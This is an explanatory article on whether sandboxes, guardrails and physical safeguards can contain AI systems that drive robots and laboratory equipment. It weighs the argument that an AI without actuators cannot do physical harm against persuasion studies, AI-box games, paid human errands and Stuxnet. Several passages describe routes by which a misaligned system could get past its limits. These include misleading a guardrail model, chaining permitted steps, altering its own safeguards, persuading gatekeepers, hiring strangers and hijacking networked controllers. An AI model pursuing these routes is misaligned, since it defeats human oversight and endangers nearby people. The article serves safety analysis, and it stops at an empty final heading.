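# Can sandboxes and physical guardrails contain an AI system that has sensors and actuators?

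## Sandboxes, guardrails, sensors and actuators

Containment means keeping an AI system's effects within limits its operators have set, whatever the system tries to do. For a program that only answers questions or writes code, the usual method is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and devices the program can reach. Robots and automated laboratory instruments complicate this because they have sensors and actuators. A sensor, such as a camera, microphone or force gauge, turns a physical quantity into data. An actuator, such as a motor, valve, heater or switch, turns a command into a physical effect.

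Containing such systems raises two questions. The first is whether people can keep an AI system away from physical means of action altogether, on the ground that software without actuators cannot move anything. The second is whether they can still contain the system if they do connect it to a machine. The answers may well differ, because withholding a robot arm takes one decision that people have to keep to, while containing a system that already drives the arm takes engineering that has to work every time the arm moves.

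The boundary between the two parts depends on what counts as physical action. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety research lab, define physical AI as AI that acts directly on the physical world, with at least one actuator and some autonomy. Their definition excludes a chatbot that persuades a technician to open a valve.

Alignment is the attempt to make a system want the right things, and containment is a precaution in case that attempt fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, therefore makes containment a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider.

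### A robot that fetches samples

The example throughout is a robot with a wheeled base and a single arm that ends in a gripper. It works in a chemistry laboratory where people walk about. When a researcher asks for sample 14 to be brought to the mass spectrometer, the robot drives to the rack, picks up the vial and takes it there. Its sensors are two cameras, a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles, and gauges in the joints. Its actuators are the motors in the wheels, arm and gripper. An AI system chooses the robot's actions. AI systems that do this for machines with sensors and actuators are called embodied agents.

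*Kinematic Analysis and Integration of Vision Algorithms for a Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes such a robot, which travels between workstations in a self-driving chemistry laboratory and handles samples with a UR5e arm from Universal Robots. *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration* (2025) puts the same arm on a base with a payload of 200 kg and links base, arm and gripper over Wi-Fi. A machine of that size can injure someone even when no chemicals are involved. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) identifies mobile robots that carry materials between stations as a central trend in laboratory automation, and people will still be working around them. *The First WARA Robotics Mobile Manipulation Challenge* (2025), based on a task from AstraZeneca's chemical laboratories, aimed to develop robots that move carts of glassware through spaces full of people.

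Developers are now connecting general-purpose language models to this equipment too. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common driver that lets an AI agent read from a device ("get temperature") or write to it ("set temperature"). Universal Robots plans to support it. A general-purpose model, and not only a program written for the job, may therefore control the fetching robot.

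### From sensor to actuator and back

An embodied agent runs in a loop. It senses, plans and issues a command, the machine moves, and the sensors pick up the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this loop, called Thea, in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its decisions. On each turn, Thea's harness collects camera images and distances to nearby obstacles, the model picks one action, the harness executes it, and the result goes into the next turn. Wang and colleagues allow only one action per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

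Faster loops run inside that one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by the group Grid Robotics, divides a robot's work into three layers and collects the times each takes in current systems. The distances in the last column are calculated from those times for a robot moving at one metre per second, a slow walking pace.

| Layer | Work on the laboratory robot | Time per decision or update | Distance at 1 m/s |
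|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide that the vial comes next, check that it arrived | Several seconds to tens of seconds for a frontier model | Several metres or more |
| Skills | Reach for the vial, grip it, steer to the bench | 5 to 200 milliseconds | 0.5 to 20 cm |
| Body control | Hold each motor to its target | 1 to 20 milliseconds | 0.1 to 2 cm |

The top row shows why nobody relies on the planning model to avoid a person who steps into the robot's path. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulated city-navigation test in which the world kept moving while the models computed their next action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes, and slower models collided more often. The paper proposes a separate event monitor, a small, fast program that watches the scene and can order a stop under fixed rules without waiting for the planner.

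A vision-language-action model usually sits in the middle row. It takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes an architecture in which the model also receives the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and outputs gripper velocities or joint torques. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model works in rounds. In each round, it processes the latest images and produces a batch of 10 to 50 actions, which the robot carries out in order before the next round. The model π0, for instance, runs about once every 500 milliseconds. The skills layer may therefore send new targets to the motors many times a second but take in new images only twice a second, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels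 half a metre between images.

The model that controls a robot often runs on a separate computer. A powerful graphics processor adds weight to a mobile robot and drains its battery. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite a loss of up to 45% in battery life and operating time when the computation happens on board. They favour a local server that connects to many robots over Wi-Fi. The computer to be contained and the machine that can hurt someone may therefore be in different rooms, connected by a radio link that must stay open for the robot to work.

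A vision-language-action model need not have a goal beyond the current instruction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that such a model may turn an instruction into a short series of movements without setting the larger objective or deciding when to stop an experiment. On the fetching robot, the planner selects sample 14 and the vision-language-action model closes the gripper on it. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the planner may also bypass that model by sending movement targets straight to the body controller, or by writing a short program that carries out several movements before the planner decides again. A limit that exists only inside the vision-language-action model would not apply to movements made in either of these ways.

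The feedback half of the control loop is weaker than the command half. When a computer program finishes, the operating system reports whether it succeeded, but a gripper that has closed may not be holding the vial. Thea therefore runs an evaluator after every manipulation, and Wang and colleagues calculate how much this helps. If a fetch takes ten steps and each succeeds 85% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 20% of the time without checking (0.85<sup>10</sup>). With up to five attempts per step and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, their formula gives about 82%, or more than 99% if the evaluator is perfect. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated grasps at an awkwardly placed vial are not. With the 90% evaluator, 1.5% of attempts also fail but are judged successful, which matters for safety because the robot could drive off after dropping the vial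 on the floor.

Stopping a robot arm has the same problem. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides a cancellation into three states (requested, accepted and completed), and a reply to the cancel command does not show that the arm has stopped moving. A command may also have been carried out even if no reply arrives, so a planner that repeats it after a timeout may dispense the same reagent twice.

### Where a limit can sit

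Suppose the agent decides to drive the robot fast through a doorway into the solvent store. To limit that action, engineers can place controls around the computer, between the model and the actuators, or around the machine.

The sandbox around the computer determines whether the agent can send commands to the wheel motors, and whether it can also reach the door lock, the ventilation and the internet. The strictest version is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Even with an air gap, designers have to consider covert channels, paths by which information leaves a system although nobody built them for communication. A sandbox controls access, so if the agent has permission to drive the base, the command "forward two metres" is acceptable whether or not the corridor is empty. Wang and colleagues write, "No sandbox contains a physical action."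 Because many physical actions are also irreversible, they conclude that the check has to come before the movement.

That check belongs to the second place, between the model and the actuators. It is a guardrail, meaning any check or limit outside the AI model that blocks or alters an unsafe action. Some guardrails are themselves learned models, called guardrail models, which judge whether an instruction, plan or action is dangerous. One might flag a trip to the solvent store that no one has asked for. A command filter is a fixed program between the AI model and the actuators that changes or blocks commands that would break a stated limit. Thea has one for its moving base. Before each motion, the filter measures the clearance around the robot, blocks navigation if no direction is free, and shortens a straight movement to the distance available. The model cannot skip or override this step.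 *HODAgent* (2026) describes a similar division for humanoid robots, in which the agent chooses the task and the layers below it are responsible for ensuring that commands are admissible.

A filter of this kind is only as reliable as its sensor readings and its list of limits. Wang and colleagues call theirs an initial attempt and leave force limits and safety around people unresolved, which are most of the problem in a shared laboratory. Written limits can also be wrong. The driver in Anthropic's standard gives the agent the safety limits that the device will enforce, based partly on what users have entered about the device, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that the entries are complete.

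The third place is the machine and the room. A motor controller can limit speed and force regardless of the command it receives. An interlock prevents a machine from operating unless a safety condition holds, so the laboratory could fit one that cuts power to the wheels while the store's door is open. Anyone within reach can press an emergency stop button. The same review calls for such stops to be independent of the model, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* explains that a stop below the model takes effect even if the model or its harness fails. The stop should put the machine in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Standing still is often safe, but not if the robot is blocking a fire exit or holding out a hot flask at chest height.

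### Accidents, misuse and systems that work against their limits

How useful each of these limits is depends on what the laboratory is guarding against. Shah and colleagues sort harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent, since the remedies differ. In a mistake, or accident, the system causes harm without realising it. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The misalignment case that matters most for containment is a system that works against its own limits. Shah and colleagues also have a fourth group, harms that arise between many agents with no single one at fault, but they set it aside. Alt and colleagues mention that an automated laboratory system could make and release a hazardous compound by accident, intentionally or on command, which would be a mistake, misalignment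 or misuse respectively.

A speed cap and a scanner that triggers a stop may well be enough to prevent an accident when a robot rounds a corner as someone steps out of an office, because nothing is searching for the scanner's blind spot. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. However, they define severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, so their view is little evidence about lesser harms in a laboratory, such as a crushed hand. Accidents can also start when the planner misunderstands what is happening. Anthropic reports that researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that errors caused by foaming samples were a physical failure and not a software bug. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study of agents running atomic-force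 microscopes, in which good scores on questions about the field did not reliably carry over to competence at the instrument. The agents also departed from their instructions in a way the study called "sleepwalking".

The same safeguards may do nothing against misuse. If someone tells the robot to take a bottle from the store and leave it on a bench where it does not belong, the robot can do so slowly and without collisions, so the speed cap, the scanner and the clearance filter would not intervene. Restricting who may give instructions would help, as would a guardrail model that screens requests or a lock that the robot cannot open. Better alignment may not help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think approaches without this effect are possible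 in principle. Their subject is future general AI, but the same tension exists on a small scale, because a robot that reliably does what its user wants will also do so when the user wants something harmful.

Safeguards are less reliable against a system that works against its limits, because it can try alternatives. It may describe a plan to the guardrail model in favourable terms, or reach a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted. Test statistics are also much less useful. If random errors hit a gap in the filter once in a million movements, that rate is reassuring about accidents but a poor guide to how often a system looking for the gap will find it. The limits most likely to hold are those the system cannot change, such as a speed cap in a controller that accepts no new settings over the network. Even there, Alt and colleagues see a problem specific to robots, because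 a machine with physical access to its own hardware might alter its built-in safeguards.

The three cases can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it, and they recommend combining the defences against misalignment and misuse. The laboratory's staff may not know which case they are facing until long after the event, if ever. A cap on speed or force works even if they do not know. But it does not control what is in the vial, so the laboratory also has to rely on safeguards that check what the robot is being asked to do, or on locks that keep the dangerous bottles out of its reach.

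## The argument that an AI without actuators cannot do physical harm

Sceptics about AI risk often point out that a program has no hands. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four premises.

1. A program produces only information. Nothing outside the computer moves, heats up or leaks unless an actuator or a person responds to that information.
2. People decide which actuators an AI system may command, and they can decide on none.
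3. People can run dangerous machinery on other software and keep the AI system from breaking into it.
4. The people who read the AI system's output will not do serious harm on its behalf, or will do it so slowly and openly that others can stop them.

It follows that an AI system without actuators cannot do serious physical harm, however intelligent it is and whatever it is trying to achieve.

Popular versions of the argument tend to stop after the second premise. The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone, because the system might still take over someone else's machine or get a person to act for it. The disagreement is mainly about these two possibilities. Hardly anyone disputes that programs produce only information. A computer also gives off heat, noise and radio waves, which matter for covert channels, but these will not hurt anyone in the next room. Few doubt that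 a laboratory could switch off the robot that fetches things for the model and leave it with a text-only screen. Whether laboratories will keep doing without such a useful robot is a separate question.

### Who has made the argument

The most practical version of this argument appears in a review of *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI far more intelligent than people could take control of the world. In the review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, proposed that programs with great physical power, such as those controlling the power grid or nuclear bombs, should be conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well. Davis also proposed that operators protect these programs from sabotage by AI systems, and thought this would take little new work because operators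 already have to protect them from human saboteurs.

Davis calls general AI potentially dangerous, wants every such machine to have an off switch it cannot block, and does not object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence. But he disputes the idea that great intelligence brings almost unlimited power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the larger brain does not give the elephant that kind of dominance.

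The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that speed alone could be decisive. An AI that thought a million times faster than a scientist would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. However, the reply does not address Davis's proposal about conventional programs, and thinking fast does not by itself give an AI control of physical equipment such as a valve. MIRI also concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than thinking speed, and people would then find it easier to monitor the AI.

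Kyle Munkittrick makes the argument more bluntly in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*. He found that he stopped believing what he read whenever an advanced AI *did* something, such as removing the atmosphere. His example is Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, which becomes dangerous only because people connect it to nuclear weapons and a robot army. It could not have reached them from a closed network. Munkittrick finds it preposterous that an AI could con the scientists who helped program it. Even if it did, he argues, a few deceived people could not give it an economy that runs without human labour, and he sees no reason to worry until such an economy exists.

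That threshold makes sense only if an AI wants to get rid of everybody and still needs the power stations kept running. An AI could cause an explosion in a solvent store without a robot economy. Munkittrick also argues that an AI would not launch nuclear weapons because doing so would destroy the infrastructure that powers it, but this argument doesn't cover accidents or misuse, where the system may have no plans for its own survival. He grants that a rogue AI might "screw up our communications networks", which could kill people if ambulances depend on them.

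In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) imagines cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out by teenagers or terrorists in one version and by an AI in the other. He sees no important difference between the two, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator". He argues that society has to find ways to stop anyone from doing harm with such machines, and that the attention to autonomous algorithms distracts from that political problem. Lanier added that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run the drones. That remark is now out of date, but his main point does not depend on it.

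A similar exchange took place under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a forum post that describes how an AI could defeat humanity with drones, cyberweapons and viruses, without exotic technology. One reader replied that the post had conceded the case for regulating uses instead of intelligence, since every step of the story relied on robot factories, armed drones or virus laboratories. The reader argued that if people keep control of those, the last step will never happen. An opponent, the reader added, would have to show that AI persuasion is too good for people to stay in control, that nobody can identify the dangerous machines in advance, or that AI systems will all cooperate against humanity.

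Under Davis's rule, the laboratory robot would follow a fixed, well-understood program, and the AI would have no control over its motors. Under Lanier's proposal, the laboratory would put the dangerous bottles behind a lock that stops anyone without authorisation, human or machine. This would still work if an AI had persuaded someone to help it, because the lock would stop the helper too. The difficulty is deciding which machines to control. An assassination drone is an easy choice, but pumps, ovens, delivery vans and laboratory heaters are useful nearly all the time and dangerous only in certain combinations.

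### An AI that only answers questions

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the purest case of an AI without actuators, an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Its section on physical control considers isolating the hardware and restricting what the system can reach, alongside other methods that limit its knowledge or shape its motives. Physical barriers are appealing because engineers can build and inspect them without understanding the AI's goals. But the system is useful only if its answers get past those barriers. The paper concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

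*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the danger with an AI that may talk only to a person called Alice. The hope is that the AI will produce new technology through her. Alice then has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because nobody could have devised them without the AI, and in effect she becomes its arms and legs. This can happen even if she is not gullible and the AI never persuades her to break a rule, because her job is to follow its instructions.

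Suppose the laboratory has disconnected its robot and a researcher asks the model how to scale up a reaction. The model suggests a temperature and an order for adding the reagents, and she sets the heater accordingly. The model has still affected the reaction's temperature, as it would if it controlled the heater directly, but the researcher can refuse its suggestions. She will probably catch a temperature that is 300 degrees too high, but she may well miss an error in the order of addition that only a specialist in that reaction would notice, especially as she is most likely to ask about reactions she does not know well.

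The If Anyone Builds It page goes further and claims that an AI cut off from the world is safe but useless, and that letting it affect the world removes the safety. This is hard to rebut for a superintelligence that designs machines nobody can check, but it is too strong as a general rule because usefulness and danger do not always rise together. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author, and a system that can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a sample is contaminated has far less influence than one that writes the laboratory's procedures. A laboratory that accepted only answers it could verify would keep part of the benefit, but it would have to turn down the most ambitious answers, which are the ones AI developers hope to sell.

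### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky used a role-play to test whether a person who had firmly decided not to help an AI could still give in. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let the AI out, although Yudkowsky would have paid them $10 and $20 respectively for holding out.

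The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game restrict both players more than a real conversation would. The AI player may not offer real money or threaten anyone in real life, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into building something dangerous does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking, may not consult friends, and must accept whatever the AI player says about the outcome of any test. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed. Neither player may ever reveal what they said.

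In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games, played after people began offering thousands of dollars to see him play. He suspected that they were merely curious. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. This brought his record to three wins in five games. The five gatekeepers were not a random sample of humanity, but even if they had been, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

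Others have played the game since. Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* and found the rules lacking. The anonymous gatekeeper of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* let the AI out. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. A reader of that account said that with a real AI he would sleep on any plausible argument and discuss it with other people, which the game does not allow.

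The games are evidence against the claim that no words could ever change the mind of someone who has resolved not to listen, but they are very weak evidence of how often that would happen. Releasing an imaginary AI costs $10 or $20 and harms nobody. Because of the players' secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a security officer or one that works only in a game. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

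### How well current systems persuade

Much better evidence now exists, although it concerns milder requests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median chat in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. To give the human persuaders a fair chance, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all of them except the random laypeople, and let the debaters choose the positions.

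| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Online workers without preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

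Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. If this result carries over from policy opinions to other subjects, an operator who has to let an AI system talk to people can make it less persuasive by capping how much it writes and how fast.

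In the experiment closest to physical action, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they believed.

The sceptics can fairly object that giving away part of a small windfall is very different from unlocking a solvent store for a stranger. Nobody in these experiments was asked to break a rule, risk their job or hurt anyone, and the participants had signed up for paid studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a persuasive AI still has to reach its target through platforms that check who is using them. The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen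 from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

The fading of persuasion matters much less in a laboratory than in an election campaign. A technician who is convinced for fifteen minutes can open a valve in that time, and changing her mind the next day won't undo what she did. Another finding suggests that people may not notice when they are being deceived. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were actually inaccurate (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

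### People who work for an AI system

An AI system without actuators may not need to persuade people to act for it if it can pay them. In early February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, an agent connects through a programming interface, searches for people by location, skills and price, sends them instructions and pays them. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists tasks such as collecting packages that require identification, signing documents, photographing buildings and setting up hardware in offices or data closets.

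Few AI agents seem to have used the platform to hire people, at least in its early weeks. According to the site's own figures, reported by Financial Express, more than 160,000 people had signed up but only 81 agents were posting jobs. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the platform probably just a gimmick. One of its examples is an agent that offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowd with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human* complains that the reported hires look like publicity stunts. Qazinform adds that people often appear to be setting up or testing the tasks themselves, so some of the supposed employers may not be acting autonomously.

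Reece Rogers, a *WIRED* reporter, spent two days offering to work for AI agents on RentAHuman and earned nothing. Ars Technica republished his account as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). At first no agent contacted him, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. After he began applying for jobs, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours, as well as an email, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

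RentAHuman now says it has more than 787,000 profiles, but this self-reported figure counts people willing to work, not completed jobs. These reports show that agents can send offers and instructions to strangers, and that many strangers would accept. They include no case in which an agent used hired workers to cause harm, and they do not show how often an agent chose a task without a person directing it.

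Even so, other people are a good safeguard only when they can see the harm in a request. The sceptics' claim that others would notice is therefore weaker for paid errands, where each person may see only a package and an address. Suppose an AI system asks one stranger after another to do something plainly dangerous. If one in a thousand agrees and one in ten of the others reports it, the chance that the system finds a helper before the first report is about 1%. If the request instead looks like an ordinary delivery, half of those asked accept, and one in a thousand of the others reports it, the chance is about 99.9%. The numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on the exact values.

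### Machinery on a network

The remaining route bypasses people and uses machines that already have actuators. A typical industrial machine has a small dedicated computer, called a controller, that reads its sensors and switches its motors, valves and heaters according to a stored program. The controller is usually connected to other computers so that engineers can update the program and settings and plant managers can follow the readings from their desks. Anyone who gains control of the controller also gains control of the actuators. An AI "without actuators" is therefore one that its operators have not permitted to use any, and it remains without them only while every other machine it can reach enforces that restriction.

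Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard historical case of software causing physical harm. It reached the centrifuge controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and made the machines run at damaging speeds. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* notes that the technicians received false information about what was happening. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's control system had an air gap, but the program crossed it with the people and equipment that had to pass through for work.

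People built Stuxnet, by most accounts for the United States and Israel, and no AI took part. It still disproves the idea that software needs somebody's permission to move matter. Davis, writing four years after Stuxnet was discovered, recommends conventional, well-understood programs. The centrifuge controllers at Natanz already ran one, but this did not help once the attackers had changed it, because such a program is predictable only while it is still the one its engineers installed. Davis also asked for protection against sabotage, and most of the safety in his proposal comes from that. If, as he says, guarding a plant against AI systems is much like guarding it against human saboteurs, who got into Natanz, then it is about as hard.

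Sceptics can also cite Stuxnet. Building it took the resources of a state and detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment. It damaged machines that Iran could replace, and enrichment continued. Outside researchers found the program and analysed it publicly. An attacker targeting a different plant would have had to learn about that plant's machinery almost from scratch. An AI system might do that work faster than people can. AI agents did break into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026, but breaking into an office network is very different from knowing which setting will wreck a particular turbine.

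### Slow, limited and detectable

The sceptics' best reply is that every indirect route is a less effective way for an AI to do harm than direct control of a machine. A robot with a vision-language-action model makes several decisions a second. A researcher following written instructions takes minutes over each step, and a hired stranger may take days or never turn up. Each of these people can also ask what the task is for. One faulty model that controls a thousand robots can make the same mistake in a thousand places before anyone reaches a stop button, but an AI that relied on a thousand people would need each of them to cooperate. A break-in at a plant takes preparation and leaves traces for defenders to find.

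But delay and traces help only if somebody uses them. The operators at Natanz had months to work out why their centrifuges were failing, but they trusted their screens. Alice can take as long as she likes to check the AI's instructions and may still not know enough to see what is wrong with them. The sceptics are right that these routes are slower and narrower, but the fourth premise also requires that others can stop the harm in time. That depends on how well people check, which varies between laboratories.

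Withholding the robot helps most against accidents, since a model without one cannot run anyone over when it misjudges a distance. It helps much less against misuse, because a person who wants to do harm can act himself and may need only instructions. A system that tries to get around its limits loses its fastest way to do physical harm, but it could still act more slowly through the staff, strangers it hires or other machines on the network. To restrict these routes, the laboratory would have to check the model's answers before acting on them and keep the model away from payment accounts and equipment controllers.

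The original argument's conclusion is too strong, because an AI system without actuators can still contribute to serious physical harm. However, it will usually do so more slowly, in fewer places at once and with more chances for someone to intervene. These limits are a benefit, but they also mean that laboratory researchers have to do physical tasks, such as fetching samples, themselves.

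## Why AI systems are given sensors and actuators anyway

Researchers who keep an AI system away from motors have to fetch their own samples every working day. Because of this extra work, people who answer the sceptics usually predict that hardly anyone will keep a capable system isolated for long, though they accept that an isolated system is safer.

### Usefulness and competition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It page that a company that keeps its AI tightly constrained will fall behind, and control of the future will pass to "a more reckless actor". They claim that an AI cut off from the world is safe but useless, so its owners have to give it some access to the world. More access earns more money, since an AI that reads a customer's email and browses the web can do more for her than one that only chats. Access can therefore spread even if every company would prefer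 that they all hold back.

In their view, much of this has already happened. They recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. Developers now train models on computers connected to the internet and let them run code, and smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can find. However, these examples are all digital, and even if the forecast is right about software, it could still be wrong, or at least early, about robots. A company can offer an email assistant to a million customers in a day and withdraw it just as fast, whereas a robot takes much longer to build and deliver, and its mistakes can put people in hospital.

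Alt and colleagues apply the argument to robots. They expect international competition to create incentives to deploy unsafe physical AI long before robust safeguards exist. Competitors stand to gain the ability to build, manufacture and produce food without depending on the supply and cost of human labour. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, add that owners of such systems could do many tasks much faster or better than everyone else, and that customers could come to depend on them.

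But a rival gains from granting access only if the AI does the job better or more cheaply than the alternatives, even with the cost of accidents, repairs and people to rescue it when it gets stuck included. A laboratory gains little by letting a language model run a centrifuge that an ordinary control program already runs well. Caution also doesn't put a company at a disadvantage when the law requires all its competitors to be equally cautious. Competition therefore encourages companies to grant profitable access, which may be much narrower than the access engineers could provide.

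### General-purpose models that drive robots

Several companies now supply models that can control many kinds of robot. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to control an entire humanoid. Its earlier models controlled only the upper body. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

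*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. The model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never been trained to fold laundry, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. The chip maker NVIDIA lets developers download its GR00T models, and in June 2026 it announced a humanoid reference design built around them for academic research (NVIDIA, 2026). Open models strengthen the competition argument, because a customer refused by a cautious supplier can download someone else's model.

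Figure has gone furthest in letting a learned system control the motors. According to its *Introducing Helix 02*, the model for its humanoid robots has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction, the middle one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the bottom one sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. The bottom layer is a neural network with ten million parameters, trained entirely in simulation, that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer can search such code for the line that limits how far a knee may bend, but a neural network has no such line, so something outside the network has to set that limit.

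Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which documents the smaller model, advises developers to leave more to conventional engineering by adding low-level controllers for collision-free motion planning, balance and force, as well as hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

| Model | What it commands | What other layers do | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Motor control of a whole humanoid or a two-armed robot | For the on-device version, Google DeepMind recommends separate motion planning, balance and force control, and hardware safety | Early-access partners |
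| Helix 02 | Every joint, 1,000 times a second | Motor electronics carry out the commands; balance is part of the learned model | Figure, on its own humanoids |
| π0.7 | Movements of the joints or of the gripper | The robot's own controllers turn these commands into motor currents | Physical Intelligence; partner companies run earlier models in the series |
| GR00T | Short sequences of relative joint movements | A whole-body controller, which may also be a learned model | Anyone who downloads it; version 1.7 is in early access |

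Commercial use is still small, and companies have exaggerated it. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, boasted that a "fleet" of its humanoids was performing end-to-end operations for the carmaker BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot had worked only outside production hours until sometime in March, and then did one limited task on the live line.

BMW Group (2026) reports, however, that the Figure 02 robot supported production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months by inserting sheet-metal parts for welding, and that its successor is now starting in logistics at the same plant. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives a total of more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour for the equivalent of 25 five-day weeks of ten-hour shifts by one machine. BMW's decision to keep using Figure's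 robots is better evidence than a demonstration video, but this was one repetitive task in one factory.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers that use its models in paid work. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. In one full shift, an Ultra robot worked with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people would have been in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Both firms keep remote staff who step in when the model fails.

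These interventions also produce training data. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's initial training, interventions per load of laundry fell by half. A company that deploys robots early therefore earns money and gets a better model, which its more cautious rivals cannot easily copy. This supports the competition argument more directly than the sales figures do, although the numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

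### Automated laboratories

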